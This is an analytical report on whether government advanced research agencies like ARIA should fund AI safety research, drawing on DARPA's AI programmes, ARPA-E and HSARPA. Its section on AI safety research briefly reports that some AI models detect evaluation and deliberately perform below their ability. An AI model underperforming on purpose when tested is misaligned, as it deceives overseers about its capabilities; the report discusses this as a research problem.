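# Should a government advanced research agency fund AI safety research, and how can its portfolio be kept focused?

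## Advanced research agencies and AI safety research

An advanced research agency is a small public funder that backs risky research through time-limited programmes, each run by one person with wide discretion. The model comes from the United States, which set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and later renamed it the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The agency's early computer network, ARPANET, became the basis of the internet, and other governments have since tried to build similar agencies. Britain's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created by an Act of 2022 and which started work in January 2023.

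ARIA spends part of its budget on AI safety research, which is meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. Its largest commitment of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme. Companies, universities and specialist institutes already do AI safety research, which raises the question of whether an agency like ARIA should fund it too. If it should, the next question is how narrow its research should be, because an agency with a small budget and permission to fund almost anything can easily spread its money thinly across many topics.

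### How the agencies work

An agency of this kind starts by hiring a scientist, engineer or entrepreneur who has an idea for a whole research programme. The post, called programme director at ARIA and program manager at DARPA, has a fixed term, which at ARIA is three to five years. The new director talks to researchers for some months and then writes a programme thesis, a public document that sets out the programme's central bet, the reasons for it and the spending plan. At ARIA, each thesis falls within an "opportunity space", a broad research area that ARIA considers important and under-explored. Outsiders can comment on the thesis before the chief executive approves a budget.

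The UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), published before the agency existed, gives an invented example of how it might fund research. An industrial engineer applies with a plan for a personal flying vehicle and within weeks receives £50,000 to spend three months on a fuller proposal. The proposal succeeds, and she gets a job and a budget of £20m over five years. She commissions work on light materials from Glasgow, Oxford and MIT, assigns fuel engineering to mixed teams of academics and companies, and pays consultants to study the transport market of 2050. Each decision needs only two signatures, and she can start or stop projects as the evidence changes.

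Every project must serve the programme's aim. A director will often pay several teams to try different routes to the same result, expecting some to drop out. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, described the review process to MPs in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). Every quarter, the director asks each team whether its project can still contribute to the programme and whether the team is working hard enough. Each project has a red, amber or green rating. Suraj Bramhavar, the first ARIA director to launch a programme, decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had thought, and moved to shut them down.

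The programme then ends. A follow-on needs a fresh case, because Gur expects parts of any thesis to be out of date after three to five years. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, went further, saying that ARIA has failed if nobody else wants to take up the work by that point. Allison Gardner, a member of the committee, was not persuaded. She pointed out that a risky experiment can need three years just to get the apparatus running, and that researchers who lose their funding at that moment go back to applying for grants. Her objection has some force in AI safety because, although short programmes suit a field in which the models change every few months, some of the underlying mathematics may well take longer than five years.

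In a research council, by contrast, researchers send in their own proposals and the council chooses among them. Britain's seven councils belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. According to UKRI, the usual process worldwide is that two or three outside experts review each proposal, a panel ranks the proposals, and the funder's leadership approves the result. UKRI recently loosened the ranking, and under the rules in *How we make decisions*, its panels now sort proposals into three tiers where they can. Proposals in the top tier are funded first, those in the middle tier compete for the remaining money, possibly through a random draw, and those in the bottom tier get nothing.

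ARIA uses outside reviewers too, but they only advise. Gur told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about panels where a reviewer demanded to know how ARIA could turn down the best person in the field, but the programme director preferred a post-doctoral researcher whose idea was closer to the thesis, and the director's choice stood. Gur argued that committees would narrow the range of research ARIA funds. That seems right, but a director with a poor thesis can spoil a whole programme, whereas a poor reviewer on a council panel spoils only a few decisions. The quarterly reviews offer only limited protection because the same director carries them out.

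### AI safety research and capability research

Much of the concern about AI safety centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model or system as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks. Some researchers look further ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary, and so do opinions about how close it is.

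AI safety research is a broad field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), prepared with the help of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides it into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The last became a separate area only in 2026, because incidents had grown and prevention alone was not enough.

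Some AI models can detect that they are being evaluated and may then perform below their ability, so researchers are trying to design tests that remain informative when this happens. For models that anyone can download and retrain, researchers aim to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and then check that retraining cannot easily restore it. A third line of work is formal verification, the basis of Safeguarded AI, which means proving that a mathematical model of a system meets a stated specification. A proof that a controller keeps a power grid stable therefore applies to the real grid only so far as the model of the grid is accurate.

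Casper and colleagues observe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods but lacked strong enough reasons to use them. A research agency can pay for new tools, but it cannot make companies adopt them.

ARIA also funds capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper, whatever its effect on safety. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records a £50m commitment to the Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed for new AI hardware that aims to cut the cost of large AI systems rapidly. That is nearly as much as the whole of Safeguarded AI. An agency with no fixed mission is entitled to fund both, but any assessment of its contribution to safety should also consider the Lab.

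The two kinds of research are hard to separate in practice. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may prevent accidents, and it also makes the model a better product. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap. For each of 26 chat models, they combined scores on a dozen tests of general ability into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation. Models with high capability scores often also did well on tests that researchers use to measure safety. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers had used to measure how well models match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. The correlation was 62.1% for LMSYS Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

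A developer can train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, a danger the paper calls safetywashing. The models tested are now old, and a correlation of this kind is better evidence about the tests than about the research. It does not show that any particular safety grant speeds up AI, but it gives a funder good reason to ask whether a safety score would have risen anyway as models grew.

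Additionality is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. The UK government warned in 2021 that ARIA should not share the cost of programmes that a private partner would have paid for in full. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Mathematics for Safe AI* later advertised a call for small projects that ruled out ideas "likely to happen without ARIA support". This rule is difficult to apply because a programme director has to guess at the plans of companies that do not publish them. If an AI company would have funded the work itself, a public grant wastes money and, worse, leaves the company with cash to spend on something else, quite possibly capability research.

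### The scale of the money

Advanced research agencies are much smaller than research councils, and ARIA is much smaller than DARPA. The British annual figures below come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which sponsors ARIA, and the programme figure comes from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

| Funder or programme | Budget | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $4,322m | US fiscal year 2026 | DARPA |
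| UKRI | £8,811m | 2025/26 | DSIT |
| ARIA | £184m | 2025/26 | DSIT |
| AI Security Institute | £66m | 2025/26 | DSIT |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Whole programme | ARIA |

The AI Security Institute is the British government's body for studying the risks of advanced AI. Its budget for one year exceeds the total budget of Safeguarded AI.

ARIA is growing, however. It began with £800m for five years, and the 2025 spending review promised at least £1bn more for the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* put the annual budget at £220m, rising to £400m by 2029/30. Spending has lagged behind these sums, partly because research contracts pay out over several years. ARIA spent £152.3m in the year to March 2026, roughly a twentieth of DARPA's annual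 budget at recent exchange rates. It had 86 staff, 15 programmes and £514.1m in active research agreements.

Safeguarded AI is an ordinary size for an ARIA programme, though slightly large. Three programmes that ARIA opened to applicants in late 2025 had budgets of between £46m and £55m each. Safeguarded AI's budget is about 7% of the agency's first £800m. The other programmes range from the genetics of mitochondria to aircraft that stay in the stratosphere for a week.

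### The arguments

DARPA's mission, meaning the problem area that law or ministers set for the whole agency, is national security. It also has an obvious client, the American armed forces, who are supposed to use what it produces. The UK government deliberately gave ARIA neither a mission nor a client, and left its leaders to balance breadth and depth. The 2021 advice was instead to give the agency a small number of missions. Gur told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that too much breadth was a risk, though he still thought ARIA would need at least a dozen opportunity spaces, and perhaps 20 in its first decade.

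An agency faces the same choice within AI safety. It could spend £59m on a modest amount of work in each of the four areas that Casper and colleagues describe, or on a single approach such as formal verification. Concentrating the money gives one approach a fair trial, but leaves the programme exposed if AI develops in a way that its director did not expect.

Supporters of a role for these agencies make three main claims, which the history of DARPA, its imitators and ARIA can help test. The first is that companies will spend too little on AI safety because it is in part a public good. Everyone gains from safer systems, but no single company can charge them all for the benefit. The second is that an agency that expects most of its programmes to miss their aims can back ideas that a cautious panel or a commercial laboratory would turn down. The third is that publicly funded researchers are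 freer to pursue and publish findings that AI companies would dislike.

Sceptics raise four objections. Specialist institutes and private funders could support the research instead, and they have more money for AI safety and staff who work on little else. The field moves so quickly that a programme's thesis may be out of date before the programme is half finished. Research that makes AI more reliable may also speed up its development, or make companies more willing to deploy it where they would otherwise have held back. Finally, a small agency needs technical advice and partners, and the AI companies that supply them may gain influence over what it funds.

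## DARPA's early artificial intelligence programmes, 1969–1993

DARPA first funded artificial intelligence research with almost no conditions, then imposed more and more of them from about 1970. Its record is a useful guide to how narrow such an agency's mandate should be, because it funded the same field under both loose and tight mandates. The fullest account is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished. The AI chapter of the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) covers a longer period in less detail.

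### Open-ended money in the 1960s

The agency, then called ARPA, set up its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted computers to work as partners to people. IPTO had a director, a few programme managers and very little paperwork, and it could approve a proposal in weeks or even days. Most of the money went to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. At MIT, a project on sharing one computer among many users received $2.3m a year from ARPA and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell, who helped found AI research at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group described its plans to ARPA only in general terms. Once the money arrived, "we did what we thought was right with it".

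The National Research Council credits this support with turning AI from a collection of small projects into an academic discipline. The support also paid for Shakey, a mobile robot built at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and for work on automatic planning and machine vision that outlasted the robot. However, the funders and the researchers were very close. Licklider apparently reviewed MIT's proposal without outside advice, and later went back to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman worry that a few favoured laboratories could shut out ideas they disliked, but found surprisingly little complaint, even from researchers outside the favoured group.

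It is hard to say how much of the success came from the freedom ARPA allowed. ARPA supplied most of America's AI funding, so it was likely to have funded most American advances in the field, whatever conditions it set.

### The Mansfield Amendment

The conditions tightened during the Vietnam War, when many in Congress thought the Pentagon was out of control. In November 1969 Congress passed a clause, promoted by Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, that restricted military research money to projects with "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The clause allowed even highly theoretical projects if officials could see a military use for them, and it did not define how close the connection had to be. Its wording was therefore looser than the ban on basic research that Roland and Shiman describe.

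The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, reported in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* that the army, navy and air force reviewed about 6,600 projects without common guidance and disqualified 434. The disqualified projects that had funding for 1970 accounted for $8.8m, about 2% of that year's research budget. The navy ended 14 years of work on preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not stay long enough for it to matter. ARPA disqualified no projects, but GAO had doubts about some of those it kept, including one costing nearly $9.6m that built computer tools for behavioural scientists.

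ARPA's director told Congress that he had already pushed his staff towards military work in 1967 and 1968. He said the main change was that they now had to write down the military relevance of every project. Lawrence Roberts, who took over IPTO in 1969, remembered a greater burden. He had to add development work to the research so that he could defend the mixture, and his submissions to Congress on AI stressed its possible impact more than its theory.

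Congress repealed the clause a year later, but the Defense Department kept the procedures it had adopted, and in 1972 the agency added "Defense" to its name. The National Research Council found that AI funding for MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford hardly shrank, while demands for interim reports and tangible results grew. The amendment therefore did little direct damage to AI research. Its larger effect was to change how programme managers had to justify their work, which mattered more once DARPA had a director who took the justifications seriously.

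### Speech Understanding Research

In 1971 Roberts started a programme to build computers that could understand continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it, and Roberts said the committee's chairman thought it impossible. Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 English words from any speaker, but a study group led by Newell persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3m a year for five years and intended to continue the programme for another five.

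Five main groups worked on the problem. Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated one, but nobody tested the system that SRI had built with a partner. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. The programme had begun without an exact test procedure, so people could disagree about whether the same results meant Harpy had passed.

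Some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the second five years. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Roland and Shiman say in passing that speech research missed its benchmarks. The National Research Council gives a fuller account of the dispute and leaves the question open. That seems right given the confusion over the tests.

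The most valuable result came from two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker. While most of their colleagues were trying to give the computer rules of grammar and information about the speaker, the Bakers relied on statistics. Their program, Dragon, which was succeeded by Harpy, matched sounds to words and then used the probability that one word would follow another to choose the likeliest sentence. Dragon was an early use of hidden Markov models, a mathematical method for inferring a sequence that cannot be observed directly (here, the words) from one that can (the sounds).

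The Bakers moved to IBM in 1975, where their software took about an hour to decode a sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and won a DARPA contract in 1986. In 1997 they released a dictation program that had a 23,000-word vocabulary and let people speak without pausing between words.

A programme with a narrow target had thus funded a method of lasting value, but DARPA ended the funding about 20 years before the method reached a mass market. The computers of 1976 were far too slow for a useful product, and IBM kept funding the research, so the cut is a poor explanation for the delay. DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984.

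### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who had worked at the electronics company RCA, ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He put six questions to anyone who wanted money, which in paraphrase were:

1. What can't current methods do?
2. How far has the technology got?
3. What is new about the proposal?
4. How would one measure success?
5. What are the milestones and the "mid-term" exams?
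6. How will the director know that the work is making progress?

None of the six questions mentions the armed forces, and a researcher with a good theoretical idea could answer them all. Roland and Shiman consider them reasonable in themselves. They caused trouble for AI because Heilmeier applied them severely and also demanded that the work directly support the military. He mocked DARPA as "NSF West", after the National Science Foundation, the civilian funder of basic research.

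A group of AI researchers visited him to object. As he remembered it, they told him his job was to give money to good people and not ask questions. He thought this was irresponsible, with some justification. When others said AI was too complicated for an outsider, he studied the material himself, and he often decided that a programme was too unfocused to fund.

Heilmeier cut speech research drastically. He also backed a simulated navy command centre and computers designed to run LISP, the main programming language of AI. The share of IPTO's money going to basic research fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to 42% in the 1980 budget. Heilmeier was only partly responsible, because the shift to applied work had begun before he arrived and DARPA's overall budget had been shrinking, after inflation, since 1970. But he held IPTO's budget flat and pushed the office further towards applied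 work. Licklider, who had returned to run IPTO, left again, and DARPA struggled to replace him.

Computer networking did well under Heilmeier. Robert Kahn, a programme manager at IPTO who was working with Vinton Cerf on the internet's basic protocols, easily satisfied him. It probably helped that Kahn and Heilmeier had been graduate students together, but Kahn also had working networks that the armed forces could use. AI researchers had much less to show. Questions like Heilmeier's favour fields that already have something to demonstrate, which is sensible when money is short but may discourage researchers whose best ideas are still at an early stage.

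### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Kahn became director of IPTO in 1979 and set out to restore basic research. Two years later Japan announced a ten-year project to build computers with human intelligence, and American fears of falling behind gave him the chance to propose a programme structured as a pyramid. Research equipment and networks formed the base, followed by better chips, faster computers, AI software and, at the top, machine intelligence. Progress in each layer was meant to support progress in the one above.

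Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in 1981, doubted that Congress would pay for a pyramid unless the plan said what the armed forces would get. Kahn thought research too unpredictable for such promises. Cooper got his way, and DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the public plan, named three applications that would "pull" the technology along:

- The Pilot's Associate, for the air force, was to help a pilot assess threats, revise plans and monitor the aircraft, and to respond to spoken commands in a noisy cockpit.
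- Battle management software, for the navy, was to track the readiness of ships, predict the results of different actions and recommend plans.
- The Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the army, was to plan a route, drive it and steer around obstacles without a person at the controls.

DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600m. It chose the applications partly because they would stretch the technology and partly because together they involved all three services, so each project had a client, at least nominally.

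The plan depended on many inventions being ready on time. The land vehicle, for example, needed software that could recognise a road from camera images, and that software needed a computer that could carry out 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second. Computers in 1983 could carry out 30 million to 40 million. The plan also relied on expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists as a set of rules, and these had to work together in ways nobody had yet achieved.

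The land vehicle is the clearest example of how deadlines can affect research. Clint Kelly, the DARPA official in charge, asked vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable and then, as he put it, "added twenty percent". They protested, and he partly relented. DARPA then added a public demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first scheduled one. The vehicle passed, covering 1,016 metres of road in just under 18 minutes and steering by its camera for 870 metres. According to DARPA, this was 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle.

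The contractor, Martin Marietta, soon found road-following much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and the low autumn sun confused the software, which could work one day and fail the next. Because another demonstration was always coming, the engineers concentrated on whatever would pass it. One program saved time by assuming the road was flat. Another, for avoiding obstacles, worked only on roads, so the engineers could not test it in a car park.

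University researchers were supposed to test their own ideas on the Autonomous Land Vehicle, but Martin Marietta was usually too busy preparing for the next demonstration to let them. Many had also started late. DARPA signed its vision contract with MIT in August 1985, almost two years after announcing the programme and three months after the vehicle's first run. Carnegie Mellon eventually built its own vehicles, called NavLab, so that its researchers could experiment and fail out of public view. DARPA later cancelled the Autonomous Land Vehicle, but NavLab was still running when Roland and Shiman finished their book.

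They judge the main parts of the programme as follows.

| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate | Produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it |
| Battle management | Gave the navy two expert systems for planning and analysis |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Passed early demonstrations, but DARPA cancelled it |
| Speech and language | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Expert systems | Useful in planning, but never became one general-purpose system |
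| Computer vision | Never produced a consistently reliable method |
| Parallel computers | Worked, but remained very hard to program for most uses |

DART, a logistics program that DARPA added partway through Strategic Computing, helped American forces move troops and equipment in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Its admirers say it repaid everything spent on AI under that initiative. The National Research Council reports a broader claim, by a former head of the agency, that DART justified the agency's entire investment in AI. Neither source shows a calculation, and the two versions differ so much in scope that the claim should not carry much weight.

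By the late 1980s it was clear that machine intelligence was not coming. DARPA moved the money to high-performance computing, very fast machines for problems such as weather prediction, and let the original programme fade from view. Roland later obtained official records showing a total cost of almost exactly $1bn. Congress never called for an accounting, though Roland and Shiman argue that it should insist on one for projects of this size. They accept that an agency like DARPA may fail in 85% of its attempts, but they think DARPA overpromised to win the money and then hid the result.

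Roland and Shiman blame the programme's failure mainly on the attempt to connect inventions that did not yet exist. Weak management made this worse. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had hired to carry out the plan, all left within months of one another in 1985, and the programme went through at least eight management schemes. Even so, they conclude that the programme probably spent its money as well as any government research programme, and better than most.

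The military applications also brought in money that Kahn might never have raised for basic research alone. According to figures collected by the National Research Council, federal spending on AI research rose from $106m in 1984 to $274m in 1988. Most of the increase was for applied work, but as DARPA's mandate tightened, its spending on basic AI research also doubled, from $22m to $44m by 1987, before falling to $36m.

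### Did narrow targets help?

DARPA's goals in the 1970s had been narrow, but there was no test that everybody accepted beforehand. In speech recognition after 1984, DARPA and the researchers agreed in advance how to measure success. Each year the National Bureau of Standards helped to test all the systems on the same material, and groups without DARPA contracts, including AT&T and Cambridge University, chose to take part. Everyone could see which techniques worked, and the good ones spread quickly into products.

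Critics of the yearly tests say the tests pushed researchers towards the same few methods. This is a serious worry, because the Bakers' statistical approach was well outside mainstream AI when they began, and a manager who backed only the favourite of 1971 would have missed it. The National Research Council concludes that funders should support competing approaches, including unfashionable ones. A funder can do this and still set a narrow goal, provided it does not also dictate the method.

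A stronger complaint is that short deadlines cut off work before its value could appear. The speech programme of the 1970s is the usual example, but the land vehicle's schedule also crowded out the research the project was meant to encourage. David Waltz, an AI researcher at the electronics company NEC, argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that products such as fraud detection and telephone speech systems would not have existed without three decades of sustained federal support for fundamental research. He may well be right about the value of the support, but that does not show it had to be unconditional, because those three decades include Heilmeier's tenure and all of Strategic Computing.

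The mandate may also have mattered less than either side believes. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. This fits with the fact that IBM's computer needed an hour for one sentence, and that the land vehicle required far more computing power than the computers of 1983 had. If hardware was the obstacle, a looser mandate would have produced more papers and perhaps better ideas, but no self-driving vehicle by 1990.

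This history cannot settle how a tight focus affects research, because nobody ran the same programme twice under different conditions. DARPA tightened its mandate in the 1970s while its budget was falling and experienced people were leaving. In the 1980s it kept a strong military focus, but money was plentiful and computers were improving fast. Any of these changes could explain the results. The record is also skewed towards cancelled projects that later proved valuable, because people forget the many that would have come to nothing.

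We also cannot know what other uses of the money might have achieved. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, his review of the book, computing professor Jonathan Bowen wondered what would have happened if Strategic Computing had backed networking instead of AI. Kahn had wanted networking in the programme, but DARPA left it out until the late 1980s, by which time the National Science Foundation had taken the lead.

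For a funder of AI safety research, the experience with speech recognition is the most encouraging part of this history and the hardest to copy. Rival laboratories can agree on how to count the words a speech system gets wrong. Safety has few measures as clear, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on several of the tests researchers have used rise with a model's general ability. An agency that set a narrow safety target today might have to spend its first year or two working out how to tell whether anyone had met it.

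## What happened when other agencies copied DARPA

Comparing DARPA's imitators is another way to judge how focus affects research, because they applied much the same way of working to fields of very different breadth. *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the American intelligence agencies formed their own version in 1998 and replaced it in 2006 with IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. Congress created others for homeland security (HSARPA), energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H). Like ARIA, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) has no fixed field.

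| Agency and year of creation | Budget | Mission | Client | Autonomy | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSARPA (2002) | Ceiling of $500m for 2003 | Homeland security | Border, coast guard and many other security bodies | Never a separate unit | Mostly conventional research |
| ARPA-E (2007, first funds in 2009) | About $350m a year | Energy | None; relies on private buyers | Own budget; director reports to the energy secretary | More patents; unclear effect on business success |
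| ARPA-H (2022) | About $1.5bn a year | Health | None; relies on companies and hospitals | Inside the National Institutes of Health, but director reports to the health secretary | Too early to tell |
| SPRIND (2019) | About €1bn planned over ten years | No fixed field | None | State-owned company, with more freedom since a law of 2023 | Too early to tell |

### Which research suits the model

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019) concluded in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that DARPA's methods suit research that serves a practical mission, on technologies at the start of their "S-curve", within an inefficient innovation system.

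An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, speeds up once researchers have solved the basic problems, and flattens as the technology nears its limits. A new kind of battery at the bottom of the curve may hold less charge than today's phone batteries, even if it could eventually hold far more. Customers have no reason to buy it yet, and most investors would rather wait. A company that makes ordinary batteries doesn't need a government agency to prompt it to improve them by 3% a year.

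An innovation system is inefficient in this sense when good ideas go undeveloped even though someone could develop them. Universities may find the work too applied, companies may find it too risky, and the people who understand the problem may never meet the people who could solve it. A programme director with money and wide discretion can bring these two groups together.

Discretion matters most at the bottom of the curve because experts there have little evidence and tend to disagree. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses ARPA-E's internal records to compare the projects its directors chose with those that ordinary peer review would have chosen. The directors tended to fund proposals that divided the reviewers, and apparently preferred those that reviewers called "creative". The projects did not perform significantly worse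 in the short term. This is good evidence that such an agency can back ideas that a cautious panel would turn down, but short-term performance cannot show whether those ideas produce more breakthroughs.

The three conditions give little guidance on how broad an agency's mission should be. Energy is an enormous field, but ARPA-E divides it into programmes. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes each programme as a single funding call and the projects chosen under it, always with a narrow scope and a limited duration. An agency can therefore have a broad mission and narrow programmes.

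John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, two former DARPA program managers, object to governments creating "ARPAs for everything" in an essay summarised in the Good Science Project's *It's a DARPA-filled Week*. They argue that goal-oriented research cannot solve every problem in American innovation. Azoulay and colleagues would presumably agree, since their conditions rule out a good deal of research.

AI safety meets the first two conditions fairly easily, since it has a practical purpose and plenty of immature methods. The third is more doubtful because AI companies have money and some motive to do the work themselves, so a programme director would have to find the parts they neglect.

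### Why HSARPA failed

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created the Department of Homeland Security by merging 22 existing bodies, and set up HSARPA within it to pursue "revolutionary changes in technologies". The Act authorised $500m for the first year, but an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

Bonvillian (2019) reports in *IARPA* that the Department of Homeland Security never let HSARPA operate as a separate unit within its science directorate, and instead put it under a more traditional budget and policy office. Much of the early team, which included many people from DARPA, left in frustration. A senior official tried to re-establish the agency between 2009 and 2013, but the first Trump administration moved away from it again. Bonvillian thought these problems were so basic that he did not evaluate HSARPA's research. The National Academies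 described its projects as conventional research and development with moderate risk, which is roughly what an agency modeled on DARPA is meant to avoid.

HSARPA's mission may have been too broad, and its portfolio was scattered. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a web page from 2016, listed the agency's users as including the border service, the Secret Service, the Coast Guard, the airport security agency, state and local bodies, private companies and first responders. The department's *HSARPA Program Managers* listed one man as responsible for pollen forensics and for work on detecting currency, counterfeit goods, invasive species and tunnels, which are hard to connect through a single research bet.

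However, the scattering may have resulted from HSARPA's weakness. An agency that controls neither its budget nor its place in the department will struggle to refuse requests from colleagues with urgent problems. Adam Cox, one of its acting directors, described "tech foraging" to Federal News Network, meaning the search for existing technology that could meet a customer's needs more cheaply. This is a sensible way to equip border guards, but it draws attention away from the immature technologies that Azoulay and colleagues had in mind.

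IARPA's example makes it harder to blame the demands of government clients. It too has government clients, the intelligence agencies, and much of its work has so little commercial value that nobody else is likely to buy it. Yet it kept DARPA's strong program managers and gave them a demanding way to measure progress. Many of its programmes are tournaments in which several teams pursue the same goal and face the same tests. According to Bonvillian, IARPA spends about a quarter of its budget on independent testing and evaluation. Senior staff, outside reviewers and future users examine each programme every six months, and IARPA typically drops at least one team per phase. Its main handicap is hiring, because a new manager needs a security clearance that can take more than a year.

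The best-supported explanation for HSARPA's failure is its loss of autonomy. This explains why staff left, and those who did knew from DARPA how much autonomy they were missing. The Department of Homeland Security probably made things worse, since it was new, preoccupied with immediate threats and had no long tradition of research. The breadth of HSARPA's mission is a weak explanation, because homeland security is no broader than energy, and ARPA-E has done much better.

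### ARPA-E

Congress gave ARPA-E stronger protection. Its director reports directly to the energy secretary, its budget is separate from the rest of the Department of Energy's (DOE), and Congress is meant to let it decide how to divide the money. The agency received its first $400m in 2009 from the economic stimulus law. By 2026 it had spent $4.21bn on more than 1,700 projects, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026).

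Venture capital investors had put large sums into clean technology between 2006 and 2008, earned poor returns and mostly left. ARPA-E's directors looked for "white space", meaning technical areas that other funders had overlooked. In 2010, nine of the 25 young companies they backed worked on energy storage, mainly because the agency had started one programme on electric-vehicle batteries and another on grid storage. They backed only one solar company, while the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), in the same department, backed eight.

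#### What happened to the first start-ups

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) used data on 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. It compared those 25 companies with three other groups: promising applicants that ARPA-E had rejected, companies funded by EERE, and all the rest. The outcomes were successful patent applications filed from 2011 to 2014, venture capital raised up to 2017, and whether each company was still in business, had been sold or had gone public by the end of 2019.

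Of the ARPA-E companies, 56% already had a patent filing and 56% already had venture capital, against 38% and 18% of the rejected applicants. The researchers therefore adjusted for earlier patents and investment, as well as for each company's age and branch of clean technology. After these adjustments, ARPA-E funding was associated with roughly twice the expected number of patents (a coefficient of about 0.7, which corresponds to a multiplier of e^0.7). When they repeated the analysis on 238 closely matched companies, the ARPA-E group again patented at about twice the expected rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.2 times.

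Neither the rejected applicants nor the EERE companies patented more than other clean-technology firms. It therefore seems unlikely that ARPA-E's companies patented more just because they received public money or because only inventive companies apply. But the directors may have been good at spotting companies that were about to patent a lot. Goldstein and colleagues could not rule this out because ARPA-E did not award grants at random. The agency also celebrates patents, so its directors may have encouraged companies to file for inventions that others would have left unpatented.

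The business results were less impressive. After 2010, 52% of the ARPA-E companies raised venture capital, against 40% of other clean-technology companies, but the gap was within the margin of error once the researchers adjusted for the companies' earlier records. In the matched sample, the ARPA-E companies raised an estimated 0.7 to 5.1 times as much as similar companies, so they may have raised slightly less or far more. The researchers found no clear difference in survival or in the chance of being sold or listed on a stock market. With only 25 companies, they could easily have missed a useful effect.

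Rejected applicants did much worse, raising venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of other clean-technology companies. One possible reason is that ARPA-E attracts unusually risky companies and its grants helped the winners catch up. Another is that ARPA-E turned down the weaker applicants. The study does not show which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether the winners would have done as well without the grants.

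#### Changing and ending projects

A director's power to intervene is central to the DARPA model. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) examines how ARPA-E's staff used that power. They could abandon a project, or expand or shrink its budget or timetable. They made changes often, especially to timetables, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good.

Projects whose budgets or timetables the staff had cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This suggests that the staff identified weak projects and limited the losses, although disruption from the cuts may also have reduced what the teams produced. Goldstein and Kearney argue that active management lets a public funder take bigger risks at the start. I expect this to hold only where a director can recognise failure early, which is easier with a battery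 than with a theory of how to control advanced AI.

ARPA-E rarely cancelled projects outright, at least in its early years. Physics Today reported in 2014 that the agency had ended 18 of its 362 projects, or 5%, and had altered many others. Some of the 362 were still running, so the final share cancelled may have been higher.

#### The official evaluations

The 2017 assessment covered ARPA-E's first six years. The committee credited much of the agency's progress to active management and to its directors' authority over programmes and projects. MIT Technology Review reported that a quarter of the teams had raised further funding, about half had published their research and 13% of projects had earned patents. *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* (Physics Today, 2017) pointed out that it was too early to expect finished technologies. The committee still concluded that the agency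 "is not failing" and needed no reform, according to Marshall's *National Academies tout research program Trump wants to kill* (2017).

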